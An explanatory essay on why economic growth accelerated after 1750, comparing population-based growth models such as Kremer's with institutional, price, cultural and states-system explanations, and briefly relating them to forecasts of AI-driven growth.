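# Institutional and Cultural Explanations of the Industrial Revolution, and Their Challenge to Population-Based Theories of Growth

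## Why growth accelerated after 1750: the competing explanations

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's change, between about 1760 and 1850, from an economy of farms, workshops and muscle to one of factories, coal and steam engines. Modern economic growth began with it. Output per person (for a whole country, roughly the same as income per person) had risen before, but the increases never lasted. This time it kept rising, first in Britain and then in more and more other countries. Scholars still disagree about why. Population-based theories, which are more popular with growth economists than with historians, hold that more people came up with more ideas, which in turn supported more people. Many economic historians instead credit something particular about Britain or Europe, such as its laws, its prices, its beliefs or the rivalry among its states.

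### Growth before 1750

People living before 1750 would hardly have noticed population growth. A 1999 United Nations series, included in the U.S. Census Bureau's collection of historical estimates, puts the world at 300 million people in AD 1 and only 310 million in 1000. Population then grew about 0.1 percent a year to reach 500 million in 1500, and a little under 0.2 percent a year to reach 790 million in 1750. Populations could also fall and stay low for centuries. *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones 1978) estimates that Europe had 36 million people in AD 200 and 26 million in 600, and did not return to 36 million until 1000.

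The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to that year's economics award, shows almost no growth in income per person in Britain and Sweden from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, although the period includes the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. This slightly understates England's growth. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) surveys estimates that historians have built from sources such as manorial accounts, probate inventories and customs records. By these estimates, English output per person grew by 0.18 percent a year between the 1270s and 1700, which meant it took about four centuries to double.

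Economists explain much of this slowness with the idea of a Malthusian economy, named after the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, in which gains in output mostly lead to more people and income per person drifts back to where it was. Suppose a valley of 1,000 people grows 1,000 tons of grain, and a better plow raises the harvest to 1,100 tons. Everyone eats 10 percent better for a while, but more children survive, and once the population reaches 1,100, each person is back to one ton. A fall in population has the opposite effect. After the Black Death, England's population fell by about 1 percent a year between the 1350s and the 1400s, and income per person rose by 0.76 percent a year because the survivors had more land each. But Broadberry points out that English incomes held steady when the population recovered, whereas in a strictly Malthusian economy they would have fallen back.

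### Britain from 1760 to 1850, and the spread of growth

The famous inventions of the period came in cotton spinning, iron making and steam power. Earlier centuries also had important inventions, but these tended to transform only one trade. The new ones led to others. Steam engines, for example, at first pumped water out of mines and later drove factories, ships and trains. The effect on national output was still gradual. The growth rates below, in percent a year, come from Broadberry, and the doubling times follow from his output figures.

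| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1270s–1700 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 315 |
| Great Britain, 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 142 |
| Great Britain, 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 58 |
| Great Britain, 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 34 |

England's income per person had already grown as fast as 0.74 percent a year after the Black Death, and slightly faster, at 0.82 percent, between the 1650s and 1700. In both periods, though, the population was shrinking. After 1800 income per person and population rose together, decade after decade, and the economist Simon Kuznets considered that combination the defining feature of modern growth. Britain also had fewer and milder years of decline, which Broadberry thinks mattered at least as much as faster growth in the good years.

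Work also shifted away from farming, partly before most of the famous machines existed. Farming employed 58 percent of English workers in 1522, but only 37 percent of British workers in 1759 and 23.5 percent in 1841. Growth in output per industrial worker accelerated later, from 0.32 percent a year between 1700 and 1759 to 0.57 percent between 1759 and 1801, and then to 1.23 percent over the next half-century.

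Output per worker can rise simply because each worker has more equipment, so economists also measure productivity, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor, capital and land. If a mill uses 10 percent more of all three and produces 21 percent more cloth, its productivity has risen by 10 percent. Better techniques, better organization and anything else that gets more output from the same inputs all raise productivity.

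Growth spread unevenly from Britain. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, income per person has grown by around 1.5 percent a year in Britain and Sweden over the last 200 years, and by nearly 2 percent in many industrial countries, enough to double incomes within a working life. A table in MIT's *History 102* measures industrialization per head on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1750 China was at 8, India at 7 and Russia at 6, and Britain was at about the same level. By 1913 Russia had reached 20 and the United States had overtaken Britain, while China had dropped to 3 and India to 2.

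The gap in incomes widened along with the gap in industry. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, estimate that Chinese income per person fell from 71 percent of the British level in 1700 to 20 percent in 1850. Broadberry and Gupta (2010), in *Indian GDP, 1600-1871*, estimate that India's fell from over 80 percent of the British level in 1650 to under 15 percent in 1871. Historians call this widening gap between Western Europe and the advanced regions of Asia the Great Divergence. Population growth was also uneven. According to VoxEU, the populations of China and France each grew by less than half between 1800 and 1938, while those of the United States and most other countries that took in immigrants grew more than tenfold.

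### Five explanations

The population-based explanation starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. A ton of coal burned in one house can't heat another, but a stove design, once invented, can be used in every house. If it saves each household a ton of coal a year, it saves 1,000 tons in a town of 1,000 households and a million tons in a country with a million. In the population–ideas model, a larger population produces more ideas and better technology then supports a larger population, so each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known version in 1993, and his account explains the acceleration without a special event in eighteenth-century Britain.

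A second explanation is institutions, the formal and informal rules that decide who may do what and who keeps the gains. These include property law, parliaments, guilds and patents. On this view, people had always had ideas, but rulers and privileged groups could seize the proceeds or block new techniques. Britain's Parliament made it harder to block them because interest groups met and bargained there.

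The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the acceleration to wages and coal prices. British labor was expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labor paid for itself in Britain but would have lost money almost anywhere else. British firms therefore had a reason to invent such machines and to keep improving them until they were profitable elsewhere too.

Other scholars give the most weight to culture, meaning shared beliefs about nature, progress, commerce and invention. Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize, argues that the Enlightenment brought people who studied why things work into contact with people who knew how to make them, and that the resulting growth of "useful knowledge" became self-reinforcing.

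The last explanation is Europe's states system, its long division into many competing states. A thinker or inventor persecuted in one country could move to another, and a government that fell behind in arms or industry was vulnerable to rivals at its border. The single empire that ruled China for most of these centuries faced less pressure from rivals and could stop a line of work throughout the country.

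Several of these explanations can be true together. Mokyr gives weight to Parliament and Britain's skilled artisans as well as to the Enlightenment. The explanations are harder to reconcile on what was lacking before 1750. According to the population account, there were too few people, while according to the other four, people's ideas could not add up to lasting growth until some other condition was met.

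### How many people lived where

Much of the argument depends on population figures, which for this period are mostly reconstructions. Broadberry and colleagues use a British population of 18.3 million in 1840. Projecting this backward at the growth rates above gives about 10.8 million in 1800 and 7.3 million in 1750. This is consistent with the 1861 census report, in Vision of Ireland's *Increase of the Population of England and Wales since 1651*, which gives 8.26 million people in 1791, excluding Scotland. For China, the same method gives 310 million in 1800 and 220 million in 1750, based on a population of 412 million in 1840 and average growth of 0.70 percent a year under the Qing dynasty.

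The table *Comparative historical estimates of world population size (in millions) and life expectancy* lists a rounder figure of 200 million for China in 1750. The 1750 figures below for Europe and India (including Pakistan) also come from this table. Its next estimates are for 1850, so the 1800 figures for those regions are interpolated assuming a constant growth rate. The world totals are from Klein Goldewijk (2005).

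| Millions of people | 1750 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| Europe without the later Soviet territory | 125 | about 160 |
| Europe with the later Soviet territory | 167 | about 220 |
| China | 200–220 | about 310 |
| India | 190 | about 210 |
| World | 815 | 985 |

The midpoint for India is close to an independent estimate by Mahalanobis and Bhattacharya, who put the subcontinent's population at 207 million in 1800. The midpoint for Europe is probably too high, since growth there sped up after 1800. Other estimates for Europe, including Asiatic Russia, are about 145 million in 1750 and 190 million in 1800. The world totals are less certain than these regional figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and describes the approach behind all of them as "educated guess-work".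 The lowest and highest estimates for 1750 in the Census Bureau's collection are 629 and 961 million, a gap larger than China's population that year.

Errors of that size do not change the main comparison. In 1750 China had nearly thirty times as many people as Britain, and India about twenty-six times as many. Britain had less than 1 percent of the world's population. If a country's own population determined where growth took off, Britain was an unlikely place for it to happen. Defenders of the population account can reply that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another. That reply depends heavily on how freely techniques actually moved between, say, Suzhou and Manchester.

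### Stable dynamics or phase change

Two kinds of growth curve come up constantly in this debate. Exponential growth has a constant rate and therefore a constant doubling time: at 2 percent a year, 100 becomes 200 after 35 years and 400 after 70. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the level already reached. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to the level Y, with a constant a:

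dY/dt = aY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

Suppose output starts at 100 and its growth rate is proportional to its level, so that it grows 1 percent a year at 100, 2 percent at 200 and 4 percent at 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and output becomes infinite after 100 years. No real economy can do that, so anyone who fits a hyperbolic curve to history has to expect that growth will eventually stop following it.

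The stable dynamics reading is that a single process, centered on rising population, drove growth from early farming to the twentieth century, and that growth rates rose slowly for thousands of years, with setbacks, until the rise became fast enough to notice around 1800. The doubling time of British output fell from 315 years to 34, which is roughly what this reading predicts.

On the phase change reading, the process of growth itself changed around the Industrial Revolution, because a barrier fell or a new feedback began. The barrier may have been energy. Before coal, nearly all work depended on food, fodder, firewood, and local wind and water, which limited how far a country could raise its energy use per person. The feedback may have been the one Mokyr describes, in which useful knowledge helps produce more useful knowledge. In a more pessimistic version, the stock of transformative inventions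 is finite, the last two centuries have used up most of it, and growth slows again as it runs out.

The population explanation fits naturally with stable dynamics, and its four rivals with a phase change, but these pairings are not strict. For instance, better institutions could have raised the number of useful ideas each person produced while population continued to drive growth.

British output figures alone do not settle whether growth after 1750 continued an earlier acceleration or broke from the past. From the 1450s to 1700, English output grew in successive half-centuries by 0.40, 0.51, 0.81, 0.41 and 0.78 percent a year; the British figures that follow are 0.49, 1.21 and 2.08. These eight numbers can be read as a noisy climb, though three centuries without much trend and then a break after 1750 is perhaps the more natural reading. But the claim of stable dynamics concerns the world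 as a whole, and for most of the world the early data are far worse than England's.

Why growth accelerated matters for forecasts of growth from AI labor. In the population–ideas model, growth kept accelerating as long as extra output led to more people, a link that broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI systems that can do research would act as additional researchers, and extra output could fund more of these systems. If stable dynamics is right, this might restart the old feedback and raise growth to roughly 30 percent a year, at which world output doubles in under three years. A forecaster who favors phase change has less reason to expect a trend from the distant past to resume, and would ask what limits growth now and whether more researchers would remove that limit. This forecaster need not predict low growth. The Nobel background paper, for example,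 uses Mokyr's work to raise the possibility that AI will strengthen the feedback between knowing why something works and knowing how to make it.

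## The model in which more people produce more ideas

The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had long argued that more people means more potential inventors. Most mathematical models of invention also implied that a larger population speeds up technological change, but economists typically dismissed this implication as inconsistent with the evidence. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) took it seriously and showed that in a Malthusian economy this effect produces growth that keeps accelerating. Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, but in his version people adopt new technology because the population has grown too large for the existing technology to support.

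### From technology to population and back

In the model, an economy produces output Y from technology A, population p and land T. Everyone works, so the population is also the labor force.

Y = A pᵅ T¹⁻ᵅ

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra workers on the same land add less and less. If α is 2/3, doubling the workers raises output by only 59 percent. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets it to 1 and it drops out. Dividing by p gives income per person:

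y = A / p¹⁻ᵅ

Better technology raises income and more people lower it. Let ȳ be the income level to which a Malthusian economy keeps returning. The simple version of the model treats the return as instant, so income always equals ȳ. Solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

so technology alone determines population. In the earlier example of a valley with 1,000 people, a plow that raised the harvest by 10 percent led to 1,100 people, but that example ignored the grain the extra people would grow. With α at 2/3 the exponent is 3, and the valley ends up with 1,000 × 1.1³ = 1,331 people, who grow 1,331 tons and eat exactly as well as before.

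The other half of the model runs from people to technology. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and because ideas are nonrival, each invention raises everyone's output. Suppose one person in a million has a useful idea each year, and each idea makes the whole economy 0.001 percent more productive. A population of 100 million then improves technology by 0.1 percent a year, and a population of 1 billion improves it by 1 percent. If g is research productivity per person,

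(dA/dt)/A = gp

The formula for p implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining the two equations gives

(dp/dt)/p = kp, where k = g/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size. If technology had improved at a constant rate instead, population would have grown exponentially.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt = kp², which is hyperbolic growth. The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/p instead of p. The rate of change of 1/p is −(dp/dt)/p², which equals −k, so 1/p falls by the same amount every year:

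1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − kt, which gives p(t) = p₀/(1 − kp₀t)

Because 1/p falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at t = 1/(kp₀), and at that date p is infinite. Under exponential growth, 1/p falls by a constant percentage each year, so it never reaches zero.

Kremer estimated from world population data that k is about 0.5 percent a year per billion people. At that value, a population of 1 billion doubles in 100 years and becomes infinite after 200. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the historical record and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade after they published.

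The curve has to fail because population can't grow fast enough to follow it. With α at 2/3, population must grow three times as fast as technology to hold income at ȳ. Once technology improves by 2 percent a year, population would have to grow by 6 percent a year, which is faster than any birth rate allows. Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, points out that output must therefore start growing faster than population well before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and income per person then begins a sustained rise.

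In Kremer's fuller version, population responds to income with a delay, and people with high incomes have fewer children. Income rises slowly for a long time, and population growth peaks and then falls because people have become richer. The model can therefore explain the end of the acceleration without a famine or an exhausted resource.

### Which assumptions matter

The simple version of the model assumes that everyone is equally inventive, whatever their income and however much is already known, and that ideas eventually reach everyone. It leaves out differences in institutions.

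Kremer relaxes the assumption that everyone is equally inventive. Poor people may invent less, which would help explain low research output in populous countries such as China and India. A larger population then has more potential inventors, but each has a lower income because land is fixed. If land's share of output is one-third, a larger population reduces total invention only if each person's inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income, so that halving income would cut inventiveness to less than an eighth of its previous level. Even this would not matter much over very long periods, because in a Malthusian economy income stays roughly constant while population grows.

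Inventiveness may also depend on how much people already know. Charles Jones had argued in 1992 that the simple version wrongly implies faster and faster productivity growth after the Second World War, when population was rising quickly. Kremer therefore adopts a more general equation:

dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

The exponent ψ measures whether inventors help one another or duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how existing technology affects the search for new technology. The simple version sets both to 1. Substituting this equation into the Malthusian half of the model makes the population growth rate proportional to p raised to the power ψ − (1−φ)(1−α). If that power is positive, the growth rate rises toward infinity as a finite date approaches.

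This condition is easy to meet. With ψ at 1 and α at 2/3, Groth's version requires only that φ be greater than −2. Population growth would still accelerate even if each person's yearly addition to technology fell nearly a hundredfold for every tenfold improvement in technology, because better technology also supports many more people. Kremer's calibration, which combines the long record with modern growth rates, gives φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. At those values, the acceleration depends on the link from technology to population. Once that link breaks, technology grows only in proportion to population growth, and its growth rate fades if population stops rising.

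The assumption about diffusion requires only that ideas eventually spread, however long they take. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer, because its education and institutions allowed it to use technology from elsewhere. He leaves modeling delays in diffusion to later research.

He also leaves economic and political institutions out of the equations, although he writes that inventiveness per person varies with them and that this variation may matter more than population over short periods or between countries. He even finds it plausible that inventiveness per person rose around 1800, either for social reasons or because a cluster of related inventions came within reach. He claims that such differences average out over very long periods if they are unrelated to population, but they may be related.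 If large populations tended to live under empires that discouraged new techniques, for instance, inventiveness per person would be lowest where population was highest. In 2001, Jones brought institutions into the model by letting property rights vary.

### Adding education and falling fertility

Kremer assumes that fertility falls at high incomes but does not explain why within the model. Galor and Weil (2000), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, keep the link from population to ideas and add parents who choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. In their model, technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated.

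Parents give their children no schooling until technological progress passes a certain speed. Where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. Schooling becomes worthwhile when methods keep changing, because parents' knowledge goes out of date and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable.

While the population is small, progress is slow and nobody invests in education. Better technology supports slightly more people, who produce slightly more ideas, and income per person stays the same. Eventually there are enough people for either stagnation or fast growth to sustain itself, but the economy stays stagnant because it started that way. When the population grows larger still, progress becomes fast enough that even parents who had no schooling find it worthwhile to educate their children. Educated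 children speed up progress, faster progress raises the value of education, and stagnation is no longer possible. This blurs the line between stable dynamics and a phase change, because the population builds up slowly over thousands of years but the resulting shift to fast growth is abrupt.

Fertility first rises and then falls. Poor parents work just enough to feed themselves, then spend the rest of their time on children, so they have more children at first as wages rise. Above a certain income, the share of time they spend on children stops rising. Education then takes up more of that time, and they have fewer children. These stages roughly match Galor and Weil's account of Western European history. Population grew about two-thirds as fast as output between 1500 and 1820, 40 percent as fast between 1820 and 1870, and 20 percent as fast between 1929 and 1990.

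Education explains Britain's first factories less convincingly, because much of the rise in schooling came after they opened. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and the average reached 5.2 years only for those born in the 1850s. Schooling therefore probably did more to sustain growth in the later nineteenth century than to start it in the eighteenth.

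### The objection that scale models do not explain where growth began

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel economics prize for work on institutions, argues in his textbook on economic growth that if scale caused modern growth, it should also explain when growth began and why it began in some places and not others. He argues that existing models don't explain this and are at best theories of growth for the world as a whole.

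Supporters can accept that description. As the Belgian example shows, Kremer never claims that larger countries will be richer or grow faster when ideas can cross borders. He also criticizes theories in which an economy jumps from stagnation to growth, because they make few predictions about when the jump will happen and classify as stagnation a past that produced the wheel, the plow and the compass.

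This reply works better for 10,000 years of history than for the century after 1750. If a technique takes 100 years to spread, the delay barely affects a curve that begins with early farming. But the same delay would cover the whole of Britain's Industrial Revolution, when most of the world's people had little or no part in the new industries. A model of world population could therefore be right about the long run and still not explain Britain's lead. The model is also of limited help in explaining when growth sped up, because the value of k is estimated from the population record itself. Growth in the model speeds up at about the right time partly because the curve was fitted to that record.

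### A sudden takeoff from combining existing goods

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, also explain the takeoff by a process that never changed, but their equation for technology does not include population. They measure technology by M, the number of different kinds of goods. People tinker with the goods they have, and occasionally a modified good or a combination of goods is a useful new one. For example, a glider and an internal combustion engine make an airplane.

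Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ = P × [α₁C(Mₜ,1) + α₂C(Mₜ,2) + α₃C(Mₜ,3) + α₄C(Mₜ,4)]

Here C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, P is the overall chance of success, and the weights α₁ to α₄ (unrelated to the earlier α) make larger combinations less likely to work. There are about 251,000 ways to choose one to four goods from 50, and about 4.1 million ways to choose them from 100, so doubling the number of goods multiplies the opportunities by about sixteen. Growth is barely noticeable for a long time, and then new goods appear so quickly that output grows faster than population. Koppl and colleagues conclude that takeoff was certain to come eventually, and that its arrival in Britain was largely an accident.

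The model's settings were chosen to fit world output since AD 1, so a good fit to that series is weak evidence. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) add a more independent test using US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They report that the model also accounts for patent citations.

An argument Kremer had made 25 years earlier poses a difficulty for the combinatorial model. He considered a model in which technology accelerates independently of population, and found that φ would have to be about 4 to match the historical record. A doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high, but technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate. The combinatorial model has almost exactly this exponent, because combinations of four goods soon outnumber all the others. Kremer also compared long-isolated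 continents and found that the larger ones had more advanced technology by 1500, which is easier to explain if the number of people matters.

Koppl and colleagues leave room for institutions, because in their model P falls when rulers or officials seize what others make. They retell a Roman story in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed so that the invention won't lower the value of gold. In their view, seizure only delays the takeoff, since even a very low P eventually produces one. But the delay can be very long, because halving P roughly doubles the time needed to reach any given number of goods, and they date the start of the process to about 300,000 years ago. A shorter delay late in the process could also decide which region takes off first. If two separate regions are each 200 years from takeoff and seizure halves P in one of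 them, that region will need about 400 years.

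## Growth models in which institutions set what a large population yields

Kremer left institutions out of his equations, and the combinatorial model reduces them to a single probability of success. Institutions have a definite role in other growth models, but the role varies. In some, they scale the number of useful ideas each person yields, so extra people always help, but more in some places than in others. In others, institutions must reach a threshold before extra people or a larger market raise the growth rate at all. In still others, population size has no effect on the growth rate. The choice of model affects how much better Britain's institutions would need to have been for it to industrialize before China, which had nearly thirty times as many people.

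### Jones's model: paying inventors

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, keeps most of Kremer's setting but adds a variable π, the share of output that pays people for inventing. The payment can come from a patent, a prize or a royal patron. It also depends on ordinary property rights, because a patent is worth little to someone who can't safely sell the product. The number of new ideas in each period is

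ΔA = δ (L_A)^λ A^φ

Here L_A is the number of people who invent, A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ corresponds to Kremer's ψ, and φ means the same as in Kremer's equation. Jones sets φ to 1/2. He sets λ to 3/4 to allow for duplicated work, so doubling the number of inventors produces 68 percent more ideas.

The pay share π determines how many people invent. Suppose 1,000 workers share 1,000 tons of grain, and 5 percent of it goes to inventors. If only 20 people invent, they get 2.5 tons each while everyone else gets slightly less than one. More people therefore take up inventing, until there are 50 inventors and everyone gets one ton. The share of workers who invent ends up equal to the share of output that pays for it, so with L workers

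ΔA = δ π^λ L^λ A^φ

Doubling inventors' share of output has the same effect on new ideas as doubling the workforce.

In Jones's simulation, the world produces about 110,000 times as many ideas a year in the twentieth century as it did just after 25,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, earlier knowledge for a factor of 4, and better property rights for a factor of 245. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, population contributes about 40 percent of the increase, earlier knowledge 12 percent and property rights 48 percent. In the 1999 draft, Jones calls the rise in inventors' pay the "single most important factor" in the transition to modern growth, and in the version published in 2001 he adds the word "arguably".

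The caution is justified because the ranking depends on the starting date. Readers can also calculate the same shares from Jones's figures for the periods in between.

| Twentieth century compared with | Population | Earlier knowledge | Property rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| AD 1–1000 | 29% | 12% | 59% |
| 1500–1900 | 31% | 14% | 55% |

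Population matters most when the comparison starts with the early civilizations, because the model assigns them unusually good property rights.

Jones also estimates that without the twentieth century's improvement in property rights, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later. He uses the term for a large, sustained rise in living standards across the world, which he models as one economy, rather than for the opening of British factories in the eighteenth century. Most of that rise came late. In the estimates he cites, income per person grew by 0.17 percent a year between 1750 and 1850, 0.88 percent over the next century, and 2.20 percent between 1950 and 1990.

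### Property rights inferred from population

Jones inferred π from estimates of world population rather than measuring property rights, choosing the value for each period that made the simulated population match the estimates. For the twentieth century he assumed a value of 5 percent, which is higher than the roughly 3 percent of output that advanced countries spend on research and development because he counts a wider range of ideas. When population grew more slowly than the model predicted even with no new ideas, he set π to zero and temporarily lowered productivity.

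The resulting series fits poorly with the history of property rights. Inventors' share of world output is 0.4 percent in the sixteenth century, zero in the seventeenth, 0.9 percent in the eighteenth and 0.4 percent in the nineteenth, before the assumed jump to 5 percent. Yet England passed its patent statute in 1624, and patent systems spread widely in the nineteenth century. The zero reflects slow population growth, from 545 million people in 1600 to 610 million in 1700, rather than evidence about how societies treated inventors.

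In practice, π includes the effect of everything that influenced invention but is missing from the rest of the model. Schooling, science, printing and cheaper travel would all show up as better property rights, as would errors in the population estimates. The factor of 245 is therefore how much invention per person must have risen if the rest of the model is right, and it doesn't establish that property rights caused the rise.

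Jones's choice of φ also depends on a judgment about property rights. When φ is high, the model implies that inventors received as much as 5 percent of output around 5000 BC, a level not reached again until the twentieth century. Jones considers this implausible and sets φ to 1/2 instead. But his finding that inventors received a far larger share in the twentieth century than in the previous thousand years holds for every value of φ he tries.

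Jones also runs the model with π fixed at 0.5 percent throughout history. It still produces thousands of years of near stagnation followed by a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, although the predicted population is too large. In his model, better institutions make modern growth start earlier, but it would eventually have started without them.

### How large the multiplier would have to be

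The same kind of equation can also compare societies. Suppose a society with N people produces θN^λ ideas a year, where θ is its institutional multiplier. If one society has 30 times as many people as another and λ is 1, the smaller one needs a θ 30 times as high to produce as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, it needs a θ only about 5.5 times as high, the square root of 30. At Jones's value of 3/4, the figure is about 13. The smaller society needs less of an institutional advantage when λ is below 1 because many of the larger society's extra inventors duplicate each other's discoveries.

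Better laws may seem able to produce a factor of 5.5, but it is harder to achieve just by paying inventors more. Jones's equation raises π to the same power as population, so the smaller society needs 30 times the larger one's share of inventors, whatever the value of λ. If 0.1 percent of workers in the larger society were inventors, the smaller one would need 3 percent. A smaller difference in shares would be enough only if the smaller society's inventors also learned more from one another, or if more of their inventions came into use.

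The choice of populations to compare matters even more. British inventors could use ideas from the rest of Europe, which had about 125 million people in 1750, excluding the later Soviet territory, compared with 200–220 million in China. If Europe is the relevant unit, its θ needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times China's to offset China's larger population when λ is 1, and about 1.3 times when λ is 0.5. Modest institutional differences could therefore explain Europe's lead over China, but they would not explain why Britain led within Europe.

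### Markets large enough to pay for innovation

Extra people may also have no effect on growth until there are enough of them. In models by the economists Pietro Peretto, Angus Chu and their coauthors, innovation has a fixed cost, and firms pay it only when the market is large enough. If developing and improving a product costs £1,000 a year and earns £1 of profit a year for every 100 people in the market, no firm innovates until the market reaches 100,000 people.

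Policy can change the population at which innovation begins. If stronger patents double the profit per customer, innovation begins at 50,000 people instead. With population growing at 0.5 percent a year, that brings the takeoff forward by about 140 years. *Effects of Patents on the Transition from Stagnation to Growth* (Chu, Kou and Wang, 2020) finds that stronger patents lead to an earlier takeoff but slower growth in the long run. Higher profits attract more firms, which leaves each firm with a smaller market and less reason to keep improving its product.

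The entry of new firms also removes the effect of population size on long-run growth. Once growth is under way, a country with twice as many people tends to have twice as many firms, so each firm has about as many customers as a firm in the smaller country. A large population still helps a country take off early.

This makes Britain's lead harder to explain if each country is a single market. At 0.5 percent growth a year, a country with 30 times as many people would reach the same trigger nearly 700 years earlier. The smaller country could go first only if the larger one had a trigger more than 30 times as high, or if the larger one's people were divided among many separate markets.

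### Guilds and competition between towns

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, argue that market size can't explain why England industrialized before China, since China's markets were larger by almost any measure. Their growth model also includes workers who stand to lose from new machines. Craft guilds, associations of people in the same trade and usually the same town, could resist such machines through lawsuits, strikes or violence.

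In their model, skilled artisans make goods by hand in two cities. A modern technology produces more per worker and can use unskilled labor, but a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt it. At first no firm is large enough to cover that cost. As markets grow, adoption becomes profitable, and the artisans form guilds to block it. The guilds stop resisting only when the industry's profits from the new technology are large enough to compensate artisans for their lower wages.

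A larger population can bring the economy to the point where guilds form, but without trade between cities it can never end their resistance. Suppose the people of an isolated town spend £1,000 a year on cloth, however it is made. If every firm adopts machines, the industry takes in no extra money to compensate the weavers. A town twice the size spends twice as much on cloth but also has twice as many weavers to compensate. If the industry can win £500 of sales from a neighboring town, it has new money to offer the weavers.

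Desmet and colleagues give an example from the English woolen industry. Workers in the West of England resisted the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth, for nearly two decades. Mill owners in Gloucester began using it on rough cloth in 1794, and workers in Wiltshire and Somerset eventually stopped resisting because they were losing business to Gloucester's cheaper mills.

To measure competition between towns, they calculate how far producers in an average English town had to go to reach as many outside customers as the town had inhabitants. The distance fell from 93 kilometers in 1400 to 44 in 1700 and 21 in 1800. By their measures, China at the end of the nineteenth century was about 200 years behind England. They also find that English counties with more competition between towns had more patents between 1690 and 1809, while market size, which includes a town's own population, had no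 positive effect.

The patent result is weaker evidence for the guild mechanism than it appears. Patents record where someone invented a machine, while the model is about where firms adopted machines. Industry can also make towns grow close together, so some of the competition after 1750 was probably a result of industrialization. The fall in distance between towns before 1700 is harder to explain that way.

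The authors set the model to match the date when English guilds began large-scale resistance, and it then predicts fairly well when that resistance ended. For China, it predicts that resistance would last well into the twentieth century. This is a better test than Jones's fit, because the model was not adjusted to match those later dates. But the model concerns the adoption of machines, and the authors acknowledge that it does not explain why China invented fewer of its own. The journal version, *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions* (2020), more cautiously describes competition between towns as a "possible contribution" to the Industrial Revolution.

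### Clans, guilds and apprenticeship

*Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2017), which covers the centuries before industrialization, gives guilds a more favorable role. Craftsmen then learned most of their skills by working beside someone who already had them. A master could take an apprentice's labor and teach him little, and the apprentice might not realize it until his training was over. Parents would send their sons to learn outside the family only if someone could punish a master who cheated.

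The model has four arrangements for training boys in a craft. In a family system, boys learn only from their fathers. In a clan system, relatives punish dishonest masters, so boys can also learn from uncles and cousins. Guilds enforce training contracts between unrelated people, but they also restrict the number of apprentices to keep their members' incomes high. In a market system, courts enforce the contracts and guilds can't restrict training.

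An apprentice who learns from several masters copies the best technique he has seen, and may then improve on it himself. If each apprentice learns from m masters with independent skills, average knowledge k changes from one generation to the next according to

k′ = (m + ν)k

where ν measures the contribution of new ideas. With one master and no new ideas, knowledge stays the same. A second master helps because he may know something the first does not. But masters in the same clan learned from the same older relatives, so a second one adds little beyond his own new ideas.

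The authors estimate how fast productivity would grow under each system. The doubling times follow from their growth rates.

| System | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% | about 6,000 |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% | about 5,800 |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% | about 820 |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% | about 610 |

In the model, the number of masters is the same by design under clans and guilds, so the whole difference between the two systems comes from the variety of what apprentices learn. Even in the market system, only about 8 apprentices in 100 would learn from a second master.

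For a given system, the size of the population has no effect on how fast knowledge grows. Population still grows faster when knowledge does, because the economy is Malthusian. Places with better training would therefore have both faster technological progress and faster population growth, even though the extra people contributed nothing to the progress. So a historical link between population and technology does not prove that more people caused more invention.

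Population does affect which system a society adopts. One assumption of the model is that the cost of establishing guilds falls as population density rises. A clan-based society already has some training outside the immediate family, so it gains less from guilds than a family-based society does and adopts them at a higher population. If the cost never falls far enough, the clan-based society never switches. The model thus combines a growth rate that does not depend on population with a population threshold for changing institutions.

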